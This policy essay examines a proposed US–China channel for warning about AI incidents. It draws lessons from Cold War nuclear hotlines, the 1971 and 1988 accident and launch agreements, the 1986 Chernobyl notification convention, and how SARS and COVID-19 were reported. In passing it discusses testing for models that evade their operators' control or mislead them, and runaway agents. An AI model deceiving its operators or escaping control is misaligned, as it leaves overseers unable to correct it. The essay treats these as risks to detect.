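How much a government was willing to send would depend on the confidentiality rules. Besides blame or a ban, the sender would have to fear that the receiver might publish the message or pass its technical details to government hackers. The sender could fairly easily tell if the receiver had published the message, but checking whether the receiver had exploited its contents would be almost impossible, which is another reason to keep the first message short.

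Follow-up is the only part with a forum, at least on paper. The SI Dialogue could review past incidents, correct the contact list and refine the trigger, but neither government has given it that job. Godek and Elmgren recommended a single standing body for both risks and incidents, modelled partly on the regular talks between the two countries' navies and air forces. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* proposes a working group that would begin with information sharing that requires little from either side, then move on to closer technical and political cooperation. Under either plan, the people sending and receiving a warning would already have met.

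### Sharing tests and threat information

The exchange of testing practice that Bessent announced would be useful even when there was no incident to report. Developers test a model before release to find out, for example, whether it can break into computer networks, help someone make a pathogen or evade its operators' control. If engineers in the two countries used similar tests, a report that a model had failed one would mean roughly the same thing in Washington and Beijing. Similar tests would also let officials define the channel's trigger partly in terms of test results.

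Both governments have some reason to want the incident channel. Xiao notes that Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, with an emphasis on evaluating frontier models, and that Xi called in July for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

The two countries would start the exchange on an uneven footing. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any model release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia cited in a column carried by Jewish World Review. The other five may test their models without publishing the results. Even so, American officials could fairly ask what they would learn in return for describing their own methods, and Chinese officials could suspect that the Americans wanted the results in order to measure how capable Chinese models were.

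One answer is to share testing methods and keep the results private. A laboratory could explain how it sets up a test for deceptive behaviour, how many times it repeats the test and what it counts as failure, without revealing how its models scored. Methods for detecting when a model misleads its operators help everyone who runs models. Tests for biological or cyber abilities are riskier to share because developers could also train models on them, so officials might begin with tests for deception and go no further.

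Bessent did not say who would take part, how often they would meet or whether companies would attend. He said the governments "expect to exchange" best practices, not that they had set up a programme to do so.

Direct sharing of threat information between American and Chinese companies would be a bigger step, and the published terms do not include it. The information could include signs that a criminal group was using a model, how the group got around safeguards, and which accounts it had opened. Without such warnings, a group banned by an American company can move to a Chinese service the same afternoon, and the Chinese company has no way of recognising it. However, no company can see what a group does with an open-weight model running on the group's own machines, so sharing between companies would miss some of the most capable attackers.

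American AI companies already have a body for exchanging some of this information, the Frontier Model Forum, but its founders were all American. The likely Chinese partners are also hard to work with at present. In September, the US agencies accused six firms of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, as Lim and Kok report. A security team at an American company would find it hard to explain sending details of its own models' weaknesses to firms that its government had accused of copying those models. The companies would probably need written permission from both governments to share information, limited to criminal activity and to facts such as malicious web addresses.

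### The case for the channel, and the doubts

Supporters mostly defend the channel as a beginning. Xiao's aims for the wider talks are modest: to manage shared risks, reduce misunderstandings and keep competition from turning into avoidable crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues, in the words of its full title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". George Chen of The Asia Group, though cautious about the wider dialogue, told ABC News that the channel set a precedent other countries might follow.

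Most of these supporters have worked for closer contact between the two countries, and some helped to prepare it, so their approval is no surprise, but their argument is still good. Officials who have never spoken to each other will do badly if their first conversation takes place during a cyberattack. If somebody tests the line in an ordinary week, they can fix a wrong number or a missing interpreter then.

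Harjani shares a common doubt about whether the two countries will make good use of the channel. Lim and Kok add that earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a patchy record. Supporters can reply that the equipment costs almost nothing, even if it goes unused. But if leaders believe that having a channel deals with AI accidents, they may put off the harder work of defining an incident and requiring companies to report one.

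Harjani also objects that the channel will do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Nobody involved has promised otherwise, and warnings are useful even if the underlying risk remains. But the objection matters more to anyone who thinks haste is the main cause of AI accidents. If they are right, the channel might help the governments survive an accident without making one less likely.

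Hawks in Washington worry instead that talks will help China. In the November 20 interview, Bessent himself called some Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne). Someone who holds that view can accept coordination and still reject cooperation. Coordination means that each government, in its own interest, tells the other enough to avoid a clash. Cooperation would mean helping the other side build safer systems, which may also be better.

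The distinction is sound, and on balance it supports the channel. A four-line message about a runaway agent gives Beijing very little that it could use to train a model. Exchanging testing practices is harder to defend on these grounds, though the United States also has an interest in making a rival's system safer, since an unsafe one can harm Americans. The strength of the case depends largely on which tests the two sides share.

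The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' complaint that US–China technology dialogues are mostly process is harder to answer from what is public so far. Since May the two governments have agreed to talk, to keep talking and to set up a line. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the resulting working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Neither government has publicly named the members of any AI working group. Publishing two names and a one-page definition of an incident would answer the sceptics better than another summit statement, and would not require either country to give up any technology.

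The channel's closeness to the trade talks is a weakness that its supporters discuss less. Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs, and the presidents are expected to take up the tariff truce when they meet in Miami in mid-December. The link has helped so far, because both men have direct access to their presidents and a reason to keep meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the work on AI accidents. The US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Shenzhen, the kind of timing Xiao had warned against. The summit went ahead anyway, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the atmosphere as warm. A warning line should not depend on good relations, since the two governments are most likely to need it when relations are bad. They could protect it by giving it to permanent staff who have no part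 in the trade talks and agreeing not to suspend it in a dispute.

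## The US–Soviet agreements to warn of nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents while they were aiming missiles at each other, so their agreements are a good test of whether a warning agreement can survive bad relations. Five are relevant here: the 1963 hotline, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the message centers created in 1987 and the 1988 agreement on missile launches. All five were executive agreements that took effect without a Senate vote, and none limited the number of weapons.

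### A text line between the capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some exchanges between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours, *Time* reported the following year. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct line to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials. Both governments included a version in their 1962 disarmament plans, but the talks stalled until the crisis had shown how slow the existing channels were. They signed the agreement to set up the line in Geneva on June 20, 1963.

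The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, not a red telephone. Messages travelled over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. The negotiators preferred text because a leader relying on a hurried interpreter could misunderstand a phrase or answer in anger, while a written message gave the staff time to check the translation and think about the reply. Time reported that President Kennedy feared a few heated words by telephone might lead to war.

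Like the 2026 AI channel, the hotline had no defined trigger, and the omission was deliberate. An American working paper of December 1962 argued that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. That was reasonable for a line between heads of government, who can decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, but a duty officer in a ministry needs more guidance.

The first substantive message came on June 5, 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The line had carried 20 messages by June 10, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War, but neither government has released an official list, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, so the total is uncertain.

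One of the 1967 messages did what the hotline's designers had hoped for. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet crews in the Mediterranean could have mistaken those aircraft for an American intervention in the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin what had happened and why the planes were flying, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt.

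Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Simon and Simon conclude that Soviet leaders saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, with no special status as an emergency line. They also find that hotline messages could move faster than other sources of information. On June 10 a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but the leaders' exchange moved so fast that the answer came too late to be useful.

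### What the 1971 agreement required

The hotline let the two governments warn each other but did not require them to. They added that duty in the Accidents Measures Agreement, a text of nine short articles signed in Washington on September 30, 1971. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, it grew out of a working group attached to the talks on limiting nuclear arms. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch warnings written for the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, reports that in those talks the Soviets had wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches and common action against attacks by third countries, while the Americans had proposed notifications.

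In Article 1, each government promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. The quoted phrase lets each government set its own standard.

The main duty, in Article 2, is to notify the other side immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might detonate, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also do everything it can to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Because the article covers unexplained incidents, a government can't delay its warning until it has found the cause. But the reference to a risk of war excludes many serious accidents. For example, the duty probably wouldn't cover a fire in a remote weapons store if nobody could mistake the fire for an attack.

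Article 3 requires each government to tell the other at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something appears to be interfering with those systems or their communications. Again, this applies only if the event could create a risk of war. Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

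Article 5 covers any other unexplained nuclear incident. Each side promises to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and each may inform the other or ask it for information. The article does not require the other side to answer. Under the remaining articles, the two sides send urgent messages over the hotline and consult when both agree to, and the agreement lasts indefinitely.

The 1971 agreement does not specify what a warning must contain, and its only deadline is "immediately". In 1976 the governments agreed on arrangements for messages known as NUCFLASH, the US military's code word for an incident that could lead to nuclear war. The National Security Archive first published the 1976 agreement in *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

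### Accidents and false alarms after 1971

There is little public evidence that either government sent the warnings that Article 3 seems to call for. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a missile fired from a submarine, and American officers held an emergency conference to assess the threat. The next month somebody at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakenly ran an exercise tape on a computer, which produced a false warning of attack. Reports of the mistake led the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to write secretly to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. He seems to have learned of the alert from those reports rather than from an American notice. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such false alerts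 were "not a rare occurrence".

American officials could have argued that they cleared up the alarm within minutes, so it never created the risk of war that Article 3 requires. The Soviet Union was no more open about its own false alarm of September 1983, which the public did not learn about until the 1990s. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, treats it as one of the two most prominent early-warning events. In both cases, warning the rival would have revealed an embarrassing fault that it could not see.

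Moscow was much quicker to report an accident in October 1986, when fire broke out on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, several hundred miles north of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev's message reached President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Gorbachev assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan thanked him and offered help.

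It is unclear whether Moscow sent the message because of the 1971 agreement. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1986) suggested another reason: "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Soviet government had tried to hide the reactor disaster that April, and records of the leadership's discussion of K-219, published by the National Security Archive (2016), suggest that it had learned from the experience. The accident would also have been hard to hide because the submarine was burning on the surface in waters that the US Navy watched closely. Silence would therefore have gained Moscow little and left the Americans to guess.

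Warnings can fail to reach the people who need them, and governments do not always send them. Norway gave notice before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, and officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. India had hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them when it accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace in March 2022. It admitted the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Alberque and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

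### Rules for the two navies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more ordinary danger. Soviet and American warships had been pushing against each other and shining lights at each other's bridges, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs wrote the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

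The agreement bans certain manoeuvres, sets out signals for ships to use and requires three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, complaints go through naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet every year to review how the rules are working. The first review led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides promised not to make mock attacks on non-military ships.

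US Navy officials later credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. This is plausible because captains had clearer rules and knew that their conduct would be discussed at the next review. But both navies were also gaining experience operating close together, and nobody can separate the two effects.

The reviews continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The review apparently went ahead, since Alberque and colleagues found that one took place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. They suggest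 that the agreement may have lasted because naval officers run it, which shelters it from politics.

The agreement did not stop deliberate provocation. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that in April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The pilots presumably did so on purpose, and a rule against misunderstandings has little effect on a crew that wants to intimidate.

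### The message centers and the launch notices

In 1983 a congressional working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. In September 1987 Reagan's and Gorbachev's foreign ministers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had a narrower purpose. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, they exchange notices required by other agreements and have no role in managing a crisis. Both opened in April 1988. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is now in the Defence Ministry.

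Much of the text concerns equipment and procedure. The two centers had to use fax machines of the same make and model, and operators could type messages to each other over the same link to sort out problems before sending anything. Translators and specialists staffed the centers. The two sides would agree on the scope and format of each type of notice, so the staff mostly had to fill in a form. Messages were confidential unless both sides decided otherwise, and representatives of the centers had to meet at least once a year. Either side could send voluntary messages as a sign of goodwill. The governments could also add new kinds of notice, and they soon did so for several arms control treaties.

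The first major addition was the agreement of May 1988 on missile launches. The 1971 agreement had required notice only of launches towards the other country, and under the naval agreement a country could warn ships and aircraft to keep out of an area without saying that a missile would land there. Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It remains valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation.

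The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. State Department, lets both sides keep some secrets. Before launching a missile from a submarine, a country has to name only the sea or the quarter of the ocean it will come from, and it can make the stated impact area as large as it likes. The other side can then tell that a missile rising from, say, the Barents Sea on Tuesday is probably a test, without learning the submarine's exact position.

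### How the agreements fared as relations worsened

The centers became far busier than the hotline. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, the centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. A year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty and stopped sending the notices it required. But Russia kept the 1988 agreement on notices of missile launches. CanIndia's *Russia to keep missile launch notifications under 1988 agreement* reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said Moscow would continue sending launch notices to avoid dangerous escalation.

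In November 2024 Russia went beyond what it had promised by warning the United States shortly before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It gave the warning even though America was helping to defend the city. The 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles such as the Oreshnik, and this launch was an attack, not a test. But American satellites would detect the launch, and Russia had good reason to make sure that nobody in Washington thought the missile was heading for NATO.

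Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption of the 1988 notices. But for the period since New START expired in February 2026, they infer that both sides are complying because neither has accused the other of stopping. This is weak evidence, since the notices are confidential.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes delayed it for years, and the governments eventually abandoned it. The center would have given each side more information than a 24-hour notice does, but it needed a building, a budget and a degree of trust that the simpler agreements did not.

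In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for urgent messages about threats to computer networks as well. Three years later President Obama warned President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this as a use of the hotline, though press reports at the time said that the message went through the centers. Either way, Washington was accusing Moscow of something it believed was deliberate. In cyber matters, governments can easily end up using a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings to make complaints.

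### Testing the comparison with AI

A missile launch is hard to hide because American and Russian satellites detect the heat of the engines. A government that doesn't announce a launch can expect its rival to see it anyway, perhaps at a dangerous moment, and the rival can check an announced launch against the time and place given. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened on screens inside secret command posts, and neither government seems to have volunteered a warning. AI accidents can likewise be visible to the other country or hidden from it. Going by the nuclear record, the United States and China are much more likely to report an intrusion that reaches the other country than a failure hidden in a laboratory.

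The other large difference is who owns the technology. A Soviet officer who found a burning missile reported it up a chain of command that ended with the officials who could notify Washington. An engineer at an AI company reports to managers, who may not tell the government. The 1971 agreement could simply refer to the country "whose nuclear weapon is involved", but with AI, the company that trained the model, the customer who ran it and the owner of the servers may be in three different countries.

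The table sets each of the main duties from 1971 beside its nearest equivalent for AI.

| Duty in the 1971 agreement | Nearest equivalent for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: maintain one's own safeguards | Security and testing rules for AI companies | Only through each country's domestic law |
| Article 2: report an unexplained weapon incident and make the weapon harmless | Report a loss of control and shut the system down | Well on the operator's own servers, badly once copies are elsewhere |
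| Article 3: report unidentified objects or interference with warning systems | Report an unexplained AI intrusion into one's own networks | Fairly well, though private firms own many of the networks |
| Article 4: announce launches towards the other country | Announce tests that could reach the other country's networks | Badly, because developers should not run such tests at all |
| Article 5: ask about an unexplained incident | Ask whether an AI system comes from the other country | Well, and without a definition of an AI incident |

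Articles 3 and 5 are the easiest to adapt to AI because they start from what the affected country can see. A government that finds an unknown AI agent in its networks can ask about it without knowing who built it. But Article 5 leaves the other side free to ignore the question, so an AI agreement should require an acknowledgment within about an hour.

The fixed form would also work for AI incidents, although its contents would have to change. A launch notice needs three facts because everyone knows what a launch is. An AI incident form would need the basic facts of a first warning, plus whether the operators can stop the system. As the 1988 rule on submarines suggests, the sender could protect secrets by giving broad categories, such as "a cloud provider in eastern China", and leaving out the name of the model. Text would still be better than voice, since officials would have to copy internet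 addresses exactly and might need to forward them to engineers within minutes.

The daily work that keeps the nuclear centers in practice would be harder to reproduce. Their staff send notices even on quiet days because other agreements require them, but the United States and China have no AI treaty that requires regular messages. An AI line might go unused for a year and then be needed in a fast-moving accident. The hotline's operators have tested their equipment every day since 1963. A daily test would show American and Chinese officials that their line worked, but they would also need to rehearse with invented incidents, including some in which the company involved is slow to tell its own government.

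## The duties to report reactor accidents and disease outbreaks

The Soviet and American warning agreements concerned weapons that the two armed forces controlled themselves. Governments have also accepted duties to report reactor accidents and disease outbreaks. These events are more like an accident at an AI company, because the first people to know are usually plant managers, doctors or local officials, who may have reasons to keep quiet. The main rules, both of which bind China, are the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations of 2005. Governments wrote the first after the Chernobyl disaster and the second after SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003.

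### How Chernobyl became known abroad

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986. Some of Sweden's automatic radiation stations detected the radioactive cloud on Sunday, but officials did not start collecting the readings systematically until Monday. By then, workers who had crossed open ground were setting off the radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. Staff could find no leak in their own reactors.

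The Swedes needed about three hours to work out what had happened, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The institute heard of the alarm at around 10 a.m. Soon after noon, defence researchers examined an air filter from a network built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident, and the wind had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. The Swedes first suspected Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer than Chernobyl, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*.

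Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation and received denials for six hours, Time reported. At 9 p.m. a Soviet newsreader read a four-sentence statement that admitted an accident had damaged a reactor but did not mention radiation.

The Soviet leadership had discussed the accident that same day. *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), a transcript from the National Security Archive, shows that Mikhail Gorbachev called for a quick announcement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic, and suggested informing friendly countries because they bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should be informed first. The transcript records no proposal to warn the countries downwind, although Prime Minister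 Nikolai Ryzhkov said the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before.

The leaders at first had bad information. The energy ministry's first report said that the fire was out and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). A Soviet journalist, Vladimir Gubarev, later told the Communist Party's Central Committee that local authorities had been paralysed without orders from Moscow. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to see that contamination would cross the border. That is believable for Saturday, but it doesn't explain why officials were still denying everything on Monday afternoon.

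### What the 1986 Convention requires

When Chernobyl exploded, no general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. The guidelines it had helped to draft, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1984, were voluntary. After the accident, experts from 62 countries wrote a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in four weeks, and governments adopted it on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

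A government must give notice of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and several other uses. It includes accidents involving private operators, because it extends to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". An AI agreement would need a similar clause to cover private operators.

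The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), divides reporting into two steps. The government must first notify the affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about these points:

- the facility and the "assumed or established" cause
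- the type and amount of radioactive material released
- the weather, monitoring results and likely course of the release
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site

A government must report the information it has at the time, without waiting for an investigation to finish, and add to it later. It may mark details as confidential. Each country must have a contact point that is always available.

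The weakest part of the Convention is its threshold for reporting, "radiological safety significance", which it does not define. The country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. Switzerland's expert objected that European countries had interpreted the accepted radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. The Swiss and the Dutch preferred to require a warning whenever an accident was bad enough for a government to take measures to protect its own people outside the plant, which outsiders could judge more easily. The Soviet authorities evacuated the city of Pripyat on April 27, so under this test they would have had to give a warning that day, one day before the alarm at Forsmark.

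The conference sent such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported. But the idea would suit AI well, because officials may argue for days about whether a runaway system threatens another country, whereas whether a company has cut a data centre off from the internet is a matter of fact.

#### Why weapons were left out

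Most experts who spoke on the issue wanted the duty to report to cover accidents with nuclear weapons too. The United States refused, citing national security and arguing that such accidents did not endanger the public enough to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if weapons were that safe, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report, and that a warning without details would not reveal any secrets.

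Under Article 3, the compromise, governments "may notify" others of accidents outside the main duty. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implied reference to weapons, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). All five nuclear powers of the time then promised to voluntarily report weapon accidents that could affect other countries. China, which had favoured full coverage, confirmed its promise in a note from its Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986).

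The exception is narrow, because the main duty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including military ones. The two superpowers accepted a duty to report accidents involving a submarine's reactor, but not its missiles. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate binding rules on AI incidents, their armed forces will probably ask for a similar exception, and a voluntary clause might be the most that either side will accept.

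#### A release that nobody admitted

In October 2017, laboratories in 28 European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in reactors. The amounts were too small to endanger the public. French researchers traced the release to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and a 2019 study pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) describes the evidence.

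Russia denied responsibility. Leonid Bolshov, who chaired a Russian commission with foreign members, pointed to low contamination in the soil around Mayak and said that a satellite might have broken up in the atmosphere. International officials had confirmed that no satellite with a suitable power source came down then. The foreign members all placed the source near Mayak, according to a French official who attended, but the Russian members disagreed. European regulators asked to take measurements at the site but did not receive a positive answer, according to *2017*, a statement from ENSREG, their joint body.

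The evidence that the release came from Mayak is strong. Even if Moscow had accepted it, officials could have argued that a harmless cloud did not meet the Convention's threshold for reporting. Instruments in other countries detected the release and showed roughly where it came from, but nobody could make Russia explain it.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Before 2005, the international health rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not cover new diseases, so China had no binding international duty to report SARS when it appeared in 2002. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced the list of three diseases with a general test in the International Health Regulations of 2005, which came into force in 2007.

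Under the newer rules, officials assess an event by asking four questions. They should finish within 48 hours, and if the answer to at least two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours, as WHO's *Reporting events* explains. Countries must always report four diseases, without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

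The pneumonia cluster in Wuhan shows how the test works. The evidence in the table comes from what the city's health commission made public on December 31, 2019, and from the general situation at the time.

| Question | Evidence on December 31, 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 27 patients, seven of them seriously ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause was unknown, and several patients had links to one market | Yes |
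| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Wuhan had many international flights, but investigators had found no clear spread between people | Disputable |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | None yet, though SARS had led to many | Disputable |

Two yes answers were enough to require a report, so China had to notify WHO even if its experts honestly believed that the disease did not spread between people. The rule's great merit is that officials can be unsure about the most important fact and still know that a report is due. China also had reason to hurry because a commercial laboratory had reported the SARS virus in one patient the day before. The virus turned out to be a relative of SARS, but a confirmed case of SARS would have required a report by itself.

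Article 6, however, counts the 24 hours from the "assessment of public health information", according to the amended text published by the Council of the European Union. A hospital can therefore keep its suspicions to itself for a week before the 24 hours begin, because national officials have nothing to assess. Political approval can also slow down a report. In Britain, the office that deals with WHO seeks the health department's approval even for a confirmed case of a disease on the compulsory list, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. An incident desk for AI would probably need similar approval, so the two governments should decide in advance who can give it at any hour.

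### China's record in SARS

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. Provincial experts had described the outbreak in an internal report by late January 2003, but under Chinese rules, infectious diseases were state secrets until the health ministry announced them. On February 10, WHO's Beijing office received a message about a "strange contagious disease" in Guangdong. The ministry replied the next day, reporting 305 cases and five deaths, and soon said the outbreak was under control.

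On February 21 an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Hong Kong's expert review later found that poor communication with Guangdong had left the city's health officials without timely information. A WHO team that reached Beijing in late March had to wait until early April for permission to visit Guangdong.

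The concealment of SARS broke down in Beijing. After the health minister said in early April that the capital had only 12 cases, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one army hospital had about 60. On April 20 the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and removed the minister and the city's mayor. SARS killed 774 people worldwide before it was contained that July.

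Chinese officials admitted some of this at the time. The head of the national disease control centre apologised in April for poor communication with the public, and a deputy health minister blamed the low figures on weak preparation and on hospitals that reported to different authorities. The divided reporting partly explains the low figures, because military hospitals did not report to the city. But it does not explain the secrecy in Guangdong, where officials knew about the outbreak weeks before they told anyone abroad.

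### The first weeks of COVID-19

After SARS, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report dangerous diseases directly to national officials. It did not work as intended in Wuhan, where a hospital reported several unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities on December 27, 2019. Three days later, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, which quickly leaked online. ProMED, a volunteer-run service that collects reports of outbreaks, circulated a translation the same day.

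WHO saw the ProMED report and the Wuhan commission's public statement on December 31. It asked China for confirmation on January 1, and Chinese officials replied on January 3 with details of 44 patients. The reply was late under the health regulations, but only by a day or two.

The more harmful delay came afterwards, and concerned whether the disease spread between people. Countries must keep sending WHO accurate and timely information after their first report. A Shanghai laboratory had the virus's genome by January 5, but it became public only on January 11, when scientists posted it without official permission. Wuhan announced no new cases from January 11 to January 16, while Hubei's provincial legislature held its annual session. Thailand reported the first case outside China on January 13. On January 20 the Chinese government's leading expert said on television that people were infecting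 each other, and on January 23 the authorities sealed off Wuhan.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of WHO's members, said in January 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also thought that WHO could have declared an emergency by January 22, eight days before it did, and that many other governments then wasted February. The Panel praised the doctors in Wuhan who had spotted the outbreak quickly.

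The Chinese government rejects the charge of concealment. In a June 2020 white paper, it said that it had acted openly and responsibly, began reporting regularly to WHO and other countries, including the United States, on January 3, and shared the virus's genome on January 12. It also said that experts needed time to study an unknown virus before they could establish how it spread.

Most of the dates in the Chinese account are accurate, and its point about uncertainty is partly valid. Wuhan had few reliable tests in early January, which could explain some of the missing cases. But the account leaves out the days when laboratories had the genome and could not publish it. And officials who were unsure about transmission could have told WHO that it was possible, instead of stressing that they had found no clear evidence of it.

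### Why officials kept quiet

Only two of these cases, COVID-19 and the ruthenium cloud, happened under a binding duty to report. Those two are the real tests of a legal duty, and they show that it changes behaviour less than its drafters hoped. Moscow in April 1986 and Beijing in early 2003 were not yet bound by those rules, although their cases are often described as broken promises too. China sent its first report on COVID-19 within days, where SARS had taken months, but the internet and the memory of SARS may have sped up the report as much as the law did.

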